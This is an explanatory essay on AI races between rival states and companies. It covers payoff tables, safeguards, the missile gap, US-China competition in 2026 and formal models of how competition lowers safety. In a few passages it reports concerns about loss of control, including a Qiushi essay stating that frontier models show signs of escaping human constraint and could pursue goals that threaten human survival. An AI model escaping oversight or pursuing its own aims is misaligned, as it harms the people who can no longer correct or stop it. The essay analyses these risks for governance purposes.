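# Making technology races safer: safeguards between rivals and common principles for unequal countries

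## What technology races, safeguards and technology divides are

A technology race is a contest in which the competitors believe that arriving first, or staying ahead, brings a large advantage. The competitors can be governments, companies, or government-backed companies. The United States and the Soviet Union raced to build nuclear weapons, biotechnology firms race for patents, and today most talk of racing concerns artificial intelligence (AI). Races tend to form around critical technologies, those that governments consider decisive for military or economic strength. Leaders in both Washington and Beijing describe AI this way. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Xi Jinping telling the Chinese Communist Party's leadership in April 2025 that AI is "a strategic technology", and Senator Ted Cruz saying the next month that "America has to beat China in the AI race".

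A race can bring useful inventions sooner. It also creates downside risk, which is harm that the race makes more likely, including accidents, misuse, war and loss of control over the technology. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) see three dangers in a race to build AI that matches or outperforms people at most mental work. A rival may win, the race may start a war, and people may lose control of systems far more intelligent than they are. Earlier arms races carried the first two dangers, but the third is new because no earlier weapon could pursue aims of its own.

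A safeguard is a technical measure, rule or agreement that reduces a downside risk while competition continues. For example, two companies can agree on a minimum level of testing and still compete for customers, and two states can remain rivals after setting up a hotline.

### When competition becomes a race

A late entrant often loses little by coming second, because it can copy the pioneer's research, see what customers want and wait for the rules to settle. Competition becomes a race when the reward for coming first is much larger than for coming second. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) defines a technological race in this way and attributes the larger reward to patents and trade secrets, customers who find it hard to switch, and early access to scarce hardware, data and researchers. The paper treats a first-mover advantage in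 AI as an assumption that may prove false. It also notes that a race may have no finishing line. Competitors may try to stay ahead year after year, and the pressure to hurry then lasts for as long as the gap between them stays small.

Rivals also have to notice each other. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the line "A race needs at least two competitors trying to win", and each competitor acts on beliefs about the other that can be badly wrong. Nobody can count AI systems the way analysts count planes or missiles, as Rendall and colleagues point out, so two governments may disagree about who is ahead. One side can therefore start racing against a rival that is not racing, and the rival may then join in.

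Technology races are dangerous because competitors give up safety for speed. Every precaution has a safety cost, the speed or performance a competitor gives up by taking it. Testing takes time, a lower top speed makes a self-driving car safer but less useful, and refusing to build a risky product means losing the revenue. A company certain of being first would take precautions to the extent that customers, courts and regulators rewarded it for them. If a rival is close behind, the same precautions may lose the company its lead, so it cuts back on them, and the rival responds by doing the same.

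Drug companies gain a great deal from reaching the market early, yet they do not compete by skipping trials. Askell and colleagues think this is most likely because regulation, liability and market pressure enforce a minimum level of safety in established industries. In 2019 they found little to enforce such a minimum in AI.

### Why others pay for haste

An externality is a cost that falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it. Askell and colleagues illustrate it with a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen cars over a possible brake fault. Failing brakes can kill a pedestrian, who had no say in the choice of car, as well as the driver. A manufacturer that never has to pay for harm to pedestrians will spend too little on brakes.

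A race makes the problem worse, because a competitor that rushes gets all the benefit of the lead but bears only part of the damage. In *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* (Conn, 2017), the Harvard psychologist Joshua Greene described cutting corners as a way of saying "My private good takes precedence over the public good". Inside one country, courts and regulators can make the company responsible pay for some of the damage. That works less well for very large accidents, since the damage may exceed what the company or its insurer could pay. It hardly works between countries, because no regulator has authority over two great powers, and a bystander country has little means of making either of them pay for an accident that crosses its border.

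### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

A table with invented numbers shows how this incentive works. Competitors A and B each choose to be careful or hasty. If both are careful, each ends up with 3. A competitor who is alone in front gains an extra 2, one who falls behind loses 2, and each hasty competitor causes damage that takes 1 from both.

| | B is careful | B is hasty |
|---|---|---|
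| **A is careful** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A is hasty** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Suppose A expects B to be careful. A then gets 3 from care and 4 from haste. If A expects B to be hasty, A gets 0 from care and 1 from haste. Haste is better by 1 in both cases. B reasons the same way, so both choose haste and get 1, when both could have got 3 by being careful. Whenever a competitor switches from care to haste, it gains 1 and reduces its rival's payoff by 3, which is the externality.

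Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and any payoffs ranked in the same order produce one. Promises do not help, because if A believes B's promise to be careful, A does best by being hasty.

Now suppose the payoff for being hasty against a careful rival falls from 4 to 2 and the other payoffs stay the same, perhaps because customers refuse an untested product when a tested one is available. Care is now the better choice against a careful rival, bringing 3 rather than 2, but haste is still better against a hasty rival, bringing 1 rather than 0. The game has two stable outcomes, one with both sides careful and one with both hasty, because neither side gains by changing its choice alone. This is the assurance game, also called the stag hunt or the trust dilemma.

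Askell and colleagues give a rule for how much trust mutual care requires. Let p be the probability, in A's judgement, that B will be careful. Care is the better choice for A when its expected payoff is higher:

3p + 0(1 − p) > 2p + 1(1 − p)

This simplifies to p > 1/2, so A should be careful if it thinks B is more likely than not to be careful too. With the original payoff of 4 instead of 2, the condition becomes 3p > 3p + 1, which is false however much A trusts B. The threshold also depends on the size of the other payoffs. If mutual care were worth 5 and haste against a careful rival were still worth 2, A should be careful whenever p is above 1/4.

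The remedy depends on which game the parties are in. In the assurance game, competitors are hasty because they fear the other side will be; in the prisoner's dilemma, as *Escaping the State of Nature* (2019) puts it, they act from both fear and greed. Information can calm fear. Verification, which means checking that a party keeps an agreement without relying on trust, can raise p above the threshold even if it misses some breaches. Where parties act from greed, the payoffs themselves need to change, through fines, liability or the loss of something the cheat values. Askell and colleagues note that any adjustment that solves the prisoner's dilemma would also solve the assurance game, but the reverse does not hold.

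Repetition can turn the harder game into the easier one. A competitor that expects to face the same rival again next year gains less from cheating today, because the rival can retaliate. Repetition helps less if one sudden advance could settle the contest, because the rival may never get the chance to retaliate.

Writers on AI disagree about which table describes the AI race. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) considers a race to superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all mental tasks. It argues that if such a system gave its owner decisive military superiority, building it would also invite a pre-emptive attack, risk loss of control and concentrate power dangerously at home. Both sides would then prefer mutual restraint, which makes the race an assurance game. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, takes the opposing view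 that a one-sided halt would "hand an enormous advantage to China". *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), which quotes that remark, argues that the answer depends on how much the winner gains and how harmful a loss of control would be.

So the disagreement is mostly about the numbers, which nobody has measured. Governments act on their own estimates anyway. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction for lack of concrete evidence, and a government that does so will assign a 4 where Katzke and Futerman assign a 2. Katzke and Futerman's argument is strongest when both governments take the danger seriously and each knows that the other does.

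The same rivals may also be playing more than one game. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, matches races for capability to the prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices to the assurance game. For the paper, a language model compared 604 AI risks involving several actors with six standard games, and each risk fitted about three of them. This machine sorting is rough, but it is a reason to ask which game applies to each safeguard instead of choosing one game for the whole rivalry.

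### Safeguards by who must act

A party can adopt some safeguards without anyone else's consent. A company can test a model before release, release it in stages or delay it, and a government can require these steps at home. In 2018 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, made an unusual promise of this kind. It said it would stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI first. But a party that adopts such a safeguard alone bears the whole burden of safety and risks getting the 0 in the table above.

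Other safeguards require both rivals to take part. Confidence-building measures, such as hotlines or advance notice, reduce misunderstanding without limiting what either side may own. Pacing, which means deliberately slowing development so that safety work can catch up, also belongs in this group when each side slows on condition that the other does. In 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping took a modest step with a joint statement that humans, not machines, must control nuclear weapons. Schive and Banin call the statement historic in *Why frontier technology governance is essential in an increasingly fragmented world*, but doubt whether it would hold under pressure.

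The last group of safeguards needs many countries to take part, because AI companies can move to wherever the rules are loosest and because accidents cross borders. It includes shared principles and mutual recognition, in which one country accepts another's tests or approvals without adopting its rules. Agreements that include more countries are usually weaker. For example, Schive and Banin count 58 states that support a non-binding political declaration on the responsible military use of AI.

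A conference at Asilomar, California, produced an early statement of the aim in January 2017. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, collected 23 principles there, each supported by at least 90% of those surveyed. Under the principle on race avoidance, teams developing AI should "actively cooperate to avoid corner cutting on safety standards". It specifies no standards, inspectors or penalties, and the AI professor Susan Craw told Conn that it would be hard to police except through people accepting it. A declaration like this has some value in an assurance game, because it gives each side a reason to expect care from the other, but it changes nothing in a prisoner's dilemma.

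### The bloc divide and the access divide

Racing also affects countries that are not in the race, and explaining how requires a few AI terms. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at the time. Building one takes a vast amount of training compute, the calculation that specialised chips perform while the model learns from data. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. A finished model consists largely of its weights, the numerical parameters that capture what it has learned (*Beyond the Binary*, 2026). If the developer publishes the weights, the model is called an open-weight model. Others can then download, run and alter it, and the developer can no longer recall it.

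The bloc divide is the separation of countries into rival groups with different suppliers, rules and political systems. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes how this divide appeared at a summit in the summer of 2026. Even allies differed in emphasis, with the American delegate advocating adoption and economic growth and the European Union's delegate warning of a race to the bottom.

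The access divide is the gap between countries that have a technology and a say over it and countries that have neither. The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel* (2026) reported that two countries hold roughly 90% of the compute behind the world's leading AI systems. The cost of running a system at the level of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, fell more than 280-fold between late 2022 and late 2024, according to a figure cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026). But a country that can afford to use older models still has no say in how new ones are built.

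A measure that narrows one divide can widen the other. If the leading powers agreed that only licensed laboratories may train frontier models, they would share a set of rules, and the bloc divide would narrow. But if all the licensed laboratories were in those powers, every other country would lose the chance to build a frontier model, and the access divide would widen. If instead one power offered poorer countries cheap chips and models on condition that they buy nothing from its rival, more countries would have the technology, but the bloc divide would widen because each of them would have joined a bloc.

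A country without specialised chips, whichever bloc it belongs to, can download a smaller open-weight model and adapt it to run on ordinary servers. *The Open-Weight Paradox* treats this benefit as inseparable from the risk, because anyone can use the same weights to remove the model's protections against misuse. Dangerous abilities spread this way after only a short delay. Britain's AI Security Institute found that the best open models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Governments alarmed by this may restrict open releases, which would most hurt the countries that depend on them.

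The two divides can also widen or narrow together. American, European and Chinese rules are diverging, and Schive and Banin warn that this could lock out innovators in emerging markets. A small company in Nairobi or Dhaka can seldom afford three approvals. If the three powers accepted one another's safety tests, the company would need only one.

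## Judging whether a race is real and what it puts at risk

The right safeguard depends on what kind of contest the parties are in, which they often misjudge. They can ask whether the rival is competing at all, whether it is pursuing the same goal, how close it is, and whether the race has an end point. A government may give up safety for nothing if it wrongly believes it is in a race, or restrain only itself if it overlooks a real one.

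### Evidence about a rival

Budgets, factories, tests and official speeches can all indicate that a rival is racing. But leaders boast, and a country that could build a weapon may have decided not to. Secrecy is also hard to interpret. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission, and he correctly concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb. But a rival may also stop publishing because it has lost interest.

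Competitors may be working hard towards different goals. Analysts can usually learn more about a rival's goal from what it builds, and in what proportions, than from its speeches. They go wrong when they assume that the rival wants what they would want in its place.

An analyst can measure how close a race is by estimating how long the follower would need to reach the leader's present position. Test scores and equipment counts help, but a single reading does not show whether the gap is growing or shrinking. A follower that copies the leader may also stay close for years without being able to overtake it.

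A finish line is a point beyond which the side behind cannot catch up. Two things help show whether a race has one: how long earlier leads lasted, and whether each advance speeds up the next. The United States tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945 and the Soviet Union followed in August 1949, so a monopoly that looked decisive lasted four years. Past leads are a weaker guide to a technology that can help improve itself.

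### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that can carry a warhead to another continent. Weeks later it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. That December, American intelligence agencies concluded that the missile programme might be on a "crash" basis. In February 1959 the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, declared that his country was mass-producing ICBMs. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 2011), a CIA history, describes how an agency paper in June accepted his claim as fact.

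The agencies' main estimate, approved in February 1960, projected how many ICBMs the Soviet Union would have on launchers. Later analysis established the actual numbers.

| Date | Actual launchers | Agencies' projection | Air Force projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The agencies' estimates of Soviet missile numbers for mid-1961 were at least 35 times too high. The low end of their range assumed the output of one factory and the high end the output of two, so the range reflected how many missiles Soviet industry could build. The best evidence of Soviet intentions was that engineers kept testing the SS-6 missile, and analysts inferred from this that the military would deploy many of them. Soviet leaders had in fact decided to deploy only a few.

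Evidence against a crash programme was available at the time. A panel of experts had expected 20 to 30 more test flights by July 1959, but found in August that there had been only 15. The agencies accepted that the pace was orderly but still projected hundreds of missiles. In February 1960 they had not yet identified any launch sites in the field.

Institutional interests probably influenced the estimates too. The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) show that in 1960 the Army and Navy predicted 50 Soviet missiles by mid-1961, the CIA 150 and the Air Force 200. The Air Force, which gave the highest estimate, operated America's long-range bombers and ICBMs.

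Spies, intercepted communications and photographs closed the information gap in late 1961. The new estimate that September, published in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), lowered the count of current Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. The Air Force dissented, estimating about 50. The better evidence also improved the agencies' forecasts. They expected 75 to 125 launchers in mid-1963, and the actual number was 91.

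The Soviet Union had been building missiles, but partly for a different purpose. The September estimate gave it 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within range of Europe. By March 1963, according to the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63* (1963), the agencies saw no sign that Soviet leaders were trying to "outstrip or even match" the number of American intercontinental weapons.

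### The Manhattan Project after 1944

The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, continued after the race that started it had ended. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and physicists who had fled Europe had good reason to fear a German bomb. But in 1942 German officials judged that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and they kept the work small. The Americans did not know this. In November 1944 Alsos, an American mission that searched for German nuclear research behind the advancing Allied armies, found papers in Strasbourg showing that German physicists had not even built a working reactor.

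The project did not slow down. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, left at the end of 1944 because the German danger had passed, but nearly all his colleagues stayed. Germany surrendered on 8 May 1945. The Americans tested a bomb on 16 July and dropped one on Hiroshima on 6 August.

By then the project had other purposes. In a 1985 memoir Rotblat recalled that some colleagues wanted to see whether the bomb would work and that others hoped it would shorten the war with Japan. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, testified in 1954 that he had regarded Russia as the enemy almost from the beginning. Fear of Germany justified starting the work, given what people knew in 1942. But nobody had decided in advance what evidence would show that the race with Germany was over, or what should happen to the project then. A government entering a race today could decide both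 at the start.

### The security dilemma

A mistaken belief in a race can produce a real one. A security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes to protect itself make another feel less safe. The second state responds in kind, and both end up less secure although neither intended to attack. After the missile gap had disappeared, the United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs by 1967. The Soviet Union built its own force and passed the American total around 1970.

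The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the security dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and when outsiders cannot tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. AI makes preparations hard to tell apart, because the same chips and models can serve hospitals and armies. Scholars disagree about whether it makes attack easier. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who fear that advanced AI could find hidden submarines or stop incoming missiles, which would leave a nuclear power unable to retaliate. James Fearon replies that countermeasures would defeat such methods. Even if he is right, a government that feared losing its deterrent might still be quick to strike in a crisis.

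### The United States and China in late 2026

American and Chinese companies are clearly racing. In September 2026, the Associated Press article *As the world debates the risks of AI* described the two countries as racing on even while they voiced concern about the risks. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American companies with dozens of strong Chinese ones. A safeguard that bound only one or two Chinese laboratories would therefore leave most competitors unrestricted.

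Comparing the effort on each side is harder. The Chinese commentator Zhou Li points to Stargate, an American plan for $500 billion of computing infrastructure (周 (2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*). Alibaba, one of China's biggest investors in AI, promised 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) over three years in February 2025. Such announcements cover different periods and include unspent money.

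Figures for computing power have similar gaps. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the AI supercomputers Epoch had traced, and China about 15%. But Epoch had traced only 10–20% of the world's total. 周 also reports a widespread view in the industry that electricity is replacing chips as the main limit on growth. If so, chip counts will be a weaker guide to who can expand.

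The best Chinese models are close behind the best American ones, though estimates of the gap vary with the test:

- Gilad Abiri, in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, cites a fall from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, ending in early 2025.
- Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, put the gap at 9% in May 2026 and 6% in June, after an average of 10–15% over the previous year. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported these figures.
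- A state newspaper gave a figure of around 3% in October, in China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

A "record low" of 6% in 2026 cannot belong to the same series as 2% in 2025, so the two figures don't show a trend. Rankings also cover only released models, not those companies keep for internal use.

A lead is more usefully measured in months than in percentages, because months show how long the leader could pause before its rival caught up. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind. They face pressures including American export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers). This warning and the short lag that Britain's AI Security Institute found between open and closed models in cyber capabilities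 suggest a lead of months rather than years.

Whether the race has a finish line depends largely on how far AI can speed up AI research. Anthropic, an American AI company, reported that in August 2026 AI systems did 26% of its research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, from the research institute the Centre for the Governance of AI, cites this report and warns that a feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own development could compress years of progress into months, though it calls the evidence preliminary. A lead of a few months could become decisive if the loop takes hold, but the race may never have a winner if rivals can keep copying each advance.

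### What each government wants

American leaders describe the goal as winning. President Trump's order of January 2025 aimed to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". In 2024, a congressional commission on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that does most mental work as well as people do. American policy has been less consistent. Rendall and colleagues note that the US government has repeatedly loosened its controls on advanced chips, for instance by letting Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China under certain conditions.

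Chinese leaders also talk of competition. Abiri quotes Xi Jinping ordering the country in 2018 to occupy "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies". But wanting to lead in AI does not necessarily mean wanting to build superintelligence first, and Rendall and colleagues find little public sign that China wants to do that. Chinese companies may be moving closer to that goal. In *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". jacquesthibs's impression is that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence.

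Chinese officials have meanwhile become more open about the dangers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence, collected their statements in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned in January 2025 against "reckless competition among countries". In July 2026 Xi called for measures to "forestall loss of control". According to Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026), Beijing's AI safety framework also warns that AI may show a self-accelerating trend.

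The starkest warning appeared on 16 November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the real challenges of global AI governance"), by 青原 (2026), warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraint. During an "intelligence explosion", it says, AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and even threaten human survival. The journal's website repeated the passage eleven days later in 求是网's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026).

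The rest of the essay is closer to established Chinese policy. 青原 condemns unilateral export controls and closed clubs of countries, defends each state's right to choose how it governs AI, and proposes that countries first cooperate on less sensitive matters such as disaster relief and public health. As jacquesthibs points out, 青原 does not call for slowing down, and some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. It still deserves more weight than a speech to foreigners, because *Qiushi* is written largely for the Party's own officials.

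The evidence therefore supports a close commercial race and a political rivalry. It does not establish that both governments are racing to superintelligence.

### Four views of the race

The Trump administration holds that staying ahead is the best protection. It argues that an American pause would not bind China, and that a government that uses AI for surveillance and military power would gain most from such a pause. It also argues that the leader finds weaknesses in software before an attacker does, and sells the systems on which other countries build. Some supporters add that a lead gives time for safety work. *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026) summarises a more cautious version from RAND, an American research organisation. Because nobody knows how AI will develop, RAND wants the United States to preserve its advantage and invest in safety and in technology to verify possible agreements. The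 case is weakest on how long a lead lasts, because if rivals catch up within months, the country gives up precautions for a brief advantage.

In UTS's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026), Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du accept that the race is real but think the rivals can make it safer. They argue that Washington can benefit from cooperation without trusting Beijing, sharing frontier models or slowing down. Both countries depend on shared software and supply chains, so both gain if they contain an AI-enabled cyber incident before it spreads through third countries. This approach is the easiest to begin because it requires the least of either government, but it does not slow development, so the dangers of haste remain.

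Those who want a joint slowdown reply that it matters little who wins if nobody can control what the winner builds. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40% of AI researchers put the chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043 at 50% or higher. Faster development leaves less time to prevent this, but a country that slows down alone may hand the lead to someone less careful. Thorbecke also wants both countries to slow down and to open direct channels through which companies and researchers can share safety information. The proposal depends on each side being able to check what the other is doing.

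A fourth group considers the race overstated and the talk of it harmful. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh distinguished the dangers of race rhetoric from those of an actual race and of one side winning. Rhetoric alone can discourage the sharing of safety research, cast foreign researchers as enemies and persuade a rival that it must race too. ÓhÉigeartaigh went further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), describing the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence as "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

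Paul Scharre, a defence analyst, argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that military spending on AI was too small to count as an arms race. He worried that fear of falling behind would lead armed forces to use systems before testing them properly. Abiri examines how people use the idea of a race, whether or not the race is real. OpenAI told the American government that state rules could "undermine" national security, and Google asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models. In 2023, Chinese regulators dropped a plan to license all generative AI services in advance, and some scholars attribute this change to the same competitive pressure.

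These critics are right that companies profit from talk of a race, but a self-serving claim can still be true. Sincere people can also be wrong about a race, as were the physicists who feared a German bomb after 1942. ÓhÉigeartaigh's description fits 2025 better than late 2026, because Chinese developers now speak openly of models that train themselves. His warning about rhetoric remains useful whether or not the race is real, because officials can stop exaggerating a rival's progress without giving up any capability.

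### Classifying the harms

The four views differ partly because people fear different harms, so it helps to separate those harms before choosing a safeguard. The table covers the five main ones.

| Harm | Effect of speed | Effect of secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| **Accident:** a system causes damage that nobody intended | Worse, because developers test less | Worse, because others repeat failures they never heard about |
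| **Misuse:** people use the technology to do deliberate harm | Worse, because tools spread before defences are ready | Mixed: hiding dangerous methods helps, but hiding weaknesses leaves users exposed |
| **War between rivals** | Worse, because a state that sees itself falling behind may strike early | Usually worse, because each side guesses at the other's strength |
| **Loss of control:** AI pursues aims of its own and people cannot stop it | Worse, because research on control has less time | Worse, because outsiders cannot check the work or see warning signs |
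| **Concentration of power:** a few people gain power that nobody can check | Worse if one competitor pulls far ahead | Worse, because courts, legislators and voters do not know what is happening |

One of these harms can lead to another. For example, an accident in a missile-warning system could start a war, and a government that fears misuse may hand control of the technology to a few officials.

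Speed makes all five worse, but the effect of secrecy is mixed, because openness that spreads power more widely can also make misuse easier. Rivals can avoid part of this trade-off by keeping weights and dangerous instructions secret while sharing incident reports and testing methods. But as Zhang and Du observe, a laboratory that reports a failure makes everyone safer while bearing the burden alone, and the report may show attackers where to look.

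## Calculating how competition changes the amount of safety

The payoff table for competitors A and B offered only two choices, care and haste, but real competitors decide how much care to take, such as how many months to test or how much computing power to devote to safety research. Economists and political scientists have built models in which each competitor chooses a level of safety and gives up some speed to reach it. These models can show which conditions make a race more dangerous, and sometimes that a sensible-sounding safeguard would backfire, but they cannot forecast the chance of a disaster because their inputs are guesses.

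### How a close rival limits the leader's safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a model, which later authors have extended, of several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, representing its skill and resources, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the AI first. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so a winner that chose s = 0.7 runs a 30% risk of disaster.

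A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, the team's loss from a rival winning. A team does not care who wins when e = 0, and a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster when e = 1.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by d. The leader chooses safety s, and the follower then has two options:

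- **Stay behind.** The leader wins, and the follower gets (1 − e)s on average.
- **Undercut the leader.** The follower starts d behind, so it can win only with a safety level below s − d. It then gets slightly less than s − d.

The follower stays behind if the first payoff is at least as large as the second:

(1 − e)s ≥ s − d

This simplifies to es ≤ d, or s ≤ d/e. The leader wants to win as safely as it can, so it chooses the highest safety level that keeps the follower from undercutting it:

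leader's safety = the smaller of 1 and d/e

If the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. If enmity is 1, safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. If enmity is 0.2 or less, the same lead is enough for complete safety. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula for the leading team's safety with any number of teams, where d is its lead over the runner-up.

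The follower never wins in this calculation, but it still causes the danger. When the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, the follower chooses 0.2, which makes their scores equal. If the leader took any more care, it would lose.

The formula supports part of the case for staying ahead, because a longer lead allows more precautions. But it assumes that the leader uses its whole lead for precautions and fears a disaster as much as everyone else. A company that would bear only a small part of the damage might keep the lead and skip the precautions. Reducing enmity does not depend on who is ahead, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest doing it by building trust, sharing discoveries and merging rival projects.

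### What competitors know about each other

Governments often assume that better information about a rival makes a race safer. To test this, Armstrong and colleagues modelled a race in which each team's capability is equally likely to be any value between 0 and a maximum μ. When μ is high, skill matters more than corner-cutting in deciding who wins.

The calculation is simplest when no team knows any capability, including its own. Each of n teams then has a 1/n chance of winning. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth es. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team wins, which costs it ε/n on average. A team stops cutting when the gain equals the cost:

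es/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1

With μ = 2 and e = 1, the paper's formulas for the three states of knowledge give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability only | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge of capabilities increases the risk here because teams can tell when cutting corners will help them. If teams know only their own capabilities, the weak ones take risks, and a reckless team wins only if all the others are weak too. If capabilities are public, danger arises whenever the top two teams are close in capability, which happens more often. Public knowledge can be safer, however, when enmity and μ are both low. With two teams and both values at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67% with public knowledge and 78% with private knowledge.

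In the model, safety is highest when laboratories know nothing about their own or each other's capabilities, but no government could adopt this as a policy because laboratories know roughly how good they are. The practical choice is whether to keep that knowledge private or make it public.

In *Racing to the Precipice* the highest score always wins, although luck plays a large part in real research. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let the weaker side win sometimes. They call the importance of a small lead "decisiveness", written m. If two states have scores k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

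exp(m·k₁) / (exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂))

At m = 0, both states are equally likely to win. A state whose score is 0.2 higher wins 55% of the time at m = 1, 73% at m = 5 and 88% at m = 10. As m grows without limit, the model approaches that of Armstrong and colleagues.

Risk generally rises with decisiveness, because cutting a corner is worth more when it is more likely to change the result. Decisiveness also determines whether openness helps. When information is public, rivals that are far apart compete less, but close rivals cut corners. In an example with enmity of 0.9, the first effect is stronger when decisiveness (m) is below about 6, so public information is safer than private. Above 6, private information is safer.

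Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to rise as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how much extra effort would achieve, and physicists were still publishing their results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and American spending soared while work on safety fell behind. This pattern suggests revealing capabilities early in a race and being more careful about revealing them near the end. The advice is hard to apply because nobody knows how to measure m in a real race. Exaggerated claims that success is near can also do harm by making rivals believe that every small lead will count.

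The historical evidence for the model is thin. Emery-Xu and colleagues give one case for each combination of knowledge and gap between rivals. They blame the American missile build-up on private information, yet the build-up continued after the United States learned that the missile gap did not exist. They also use South Africa's secret nuclear programme as an example of a small gap, although both superpowers were far ahead.

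The model also covers the risk from tests by the side that eventually loses. If the winner and the loser contribute equally to the overall risk, each gets less of the benefit of its own care and so takes less care. With enmity of 0.9 and no information about capabilities, both sides choose only 55% of the safety they would choose if the winner alone could cause a disaster (unless the risk is low enough for them to choose complete safety). An agreement that covers only the leader would miss the danger from the other side's tests.

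### Laggards that still have a chance

In Armstrong and colleagues' formula, a tie is the most dangerous position because a lead of zero gives zero safety. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a tie can be safer than a gap. In its model, two states learn about a technology over time, and each decides when to use it and which version to use. A state that uses the most powerful version it can build runs a high risk of disaster. With more knowledge, it can get the same performance at a lower risk from a version it understands better. At the highest level of knowledge, the technology is safe.

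Consider two tied states below that level. If both wait until the technology is safe, each has an even chance of winning, so waiting costs each of them e/2 on average. Let h be the chance that using a cautious version today ends the race, in victory or disaster, and let δ be the chance that it ends in disaster. Acting now removes the expected loss of e/2 with probability h but adds a disaster with probability δ. A state therefore acts early if

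eh/2 > δ, or eh > 2δ

With δ at 1% and h at 20%, both states wait if enmity is below 0.1 and act early if it is higher. This matches the paper's condition for a race with no risk.

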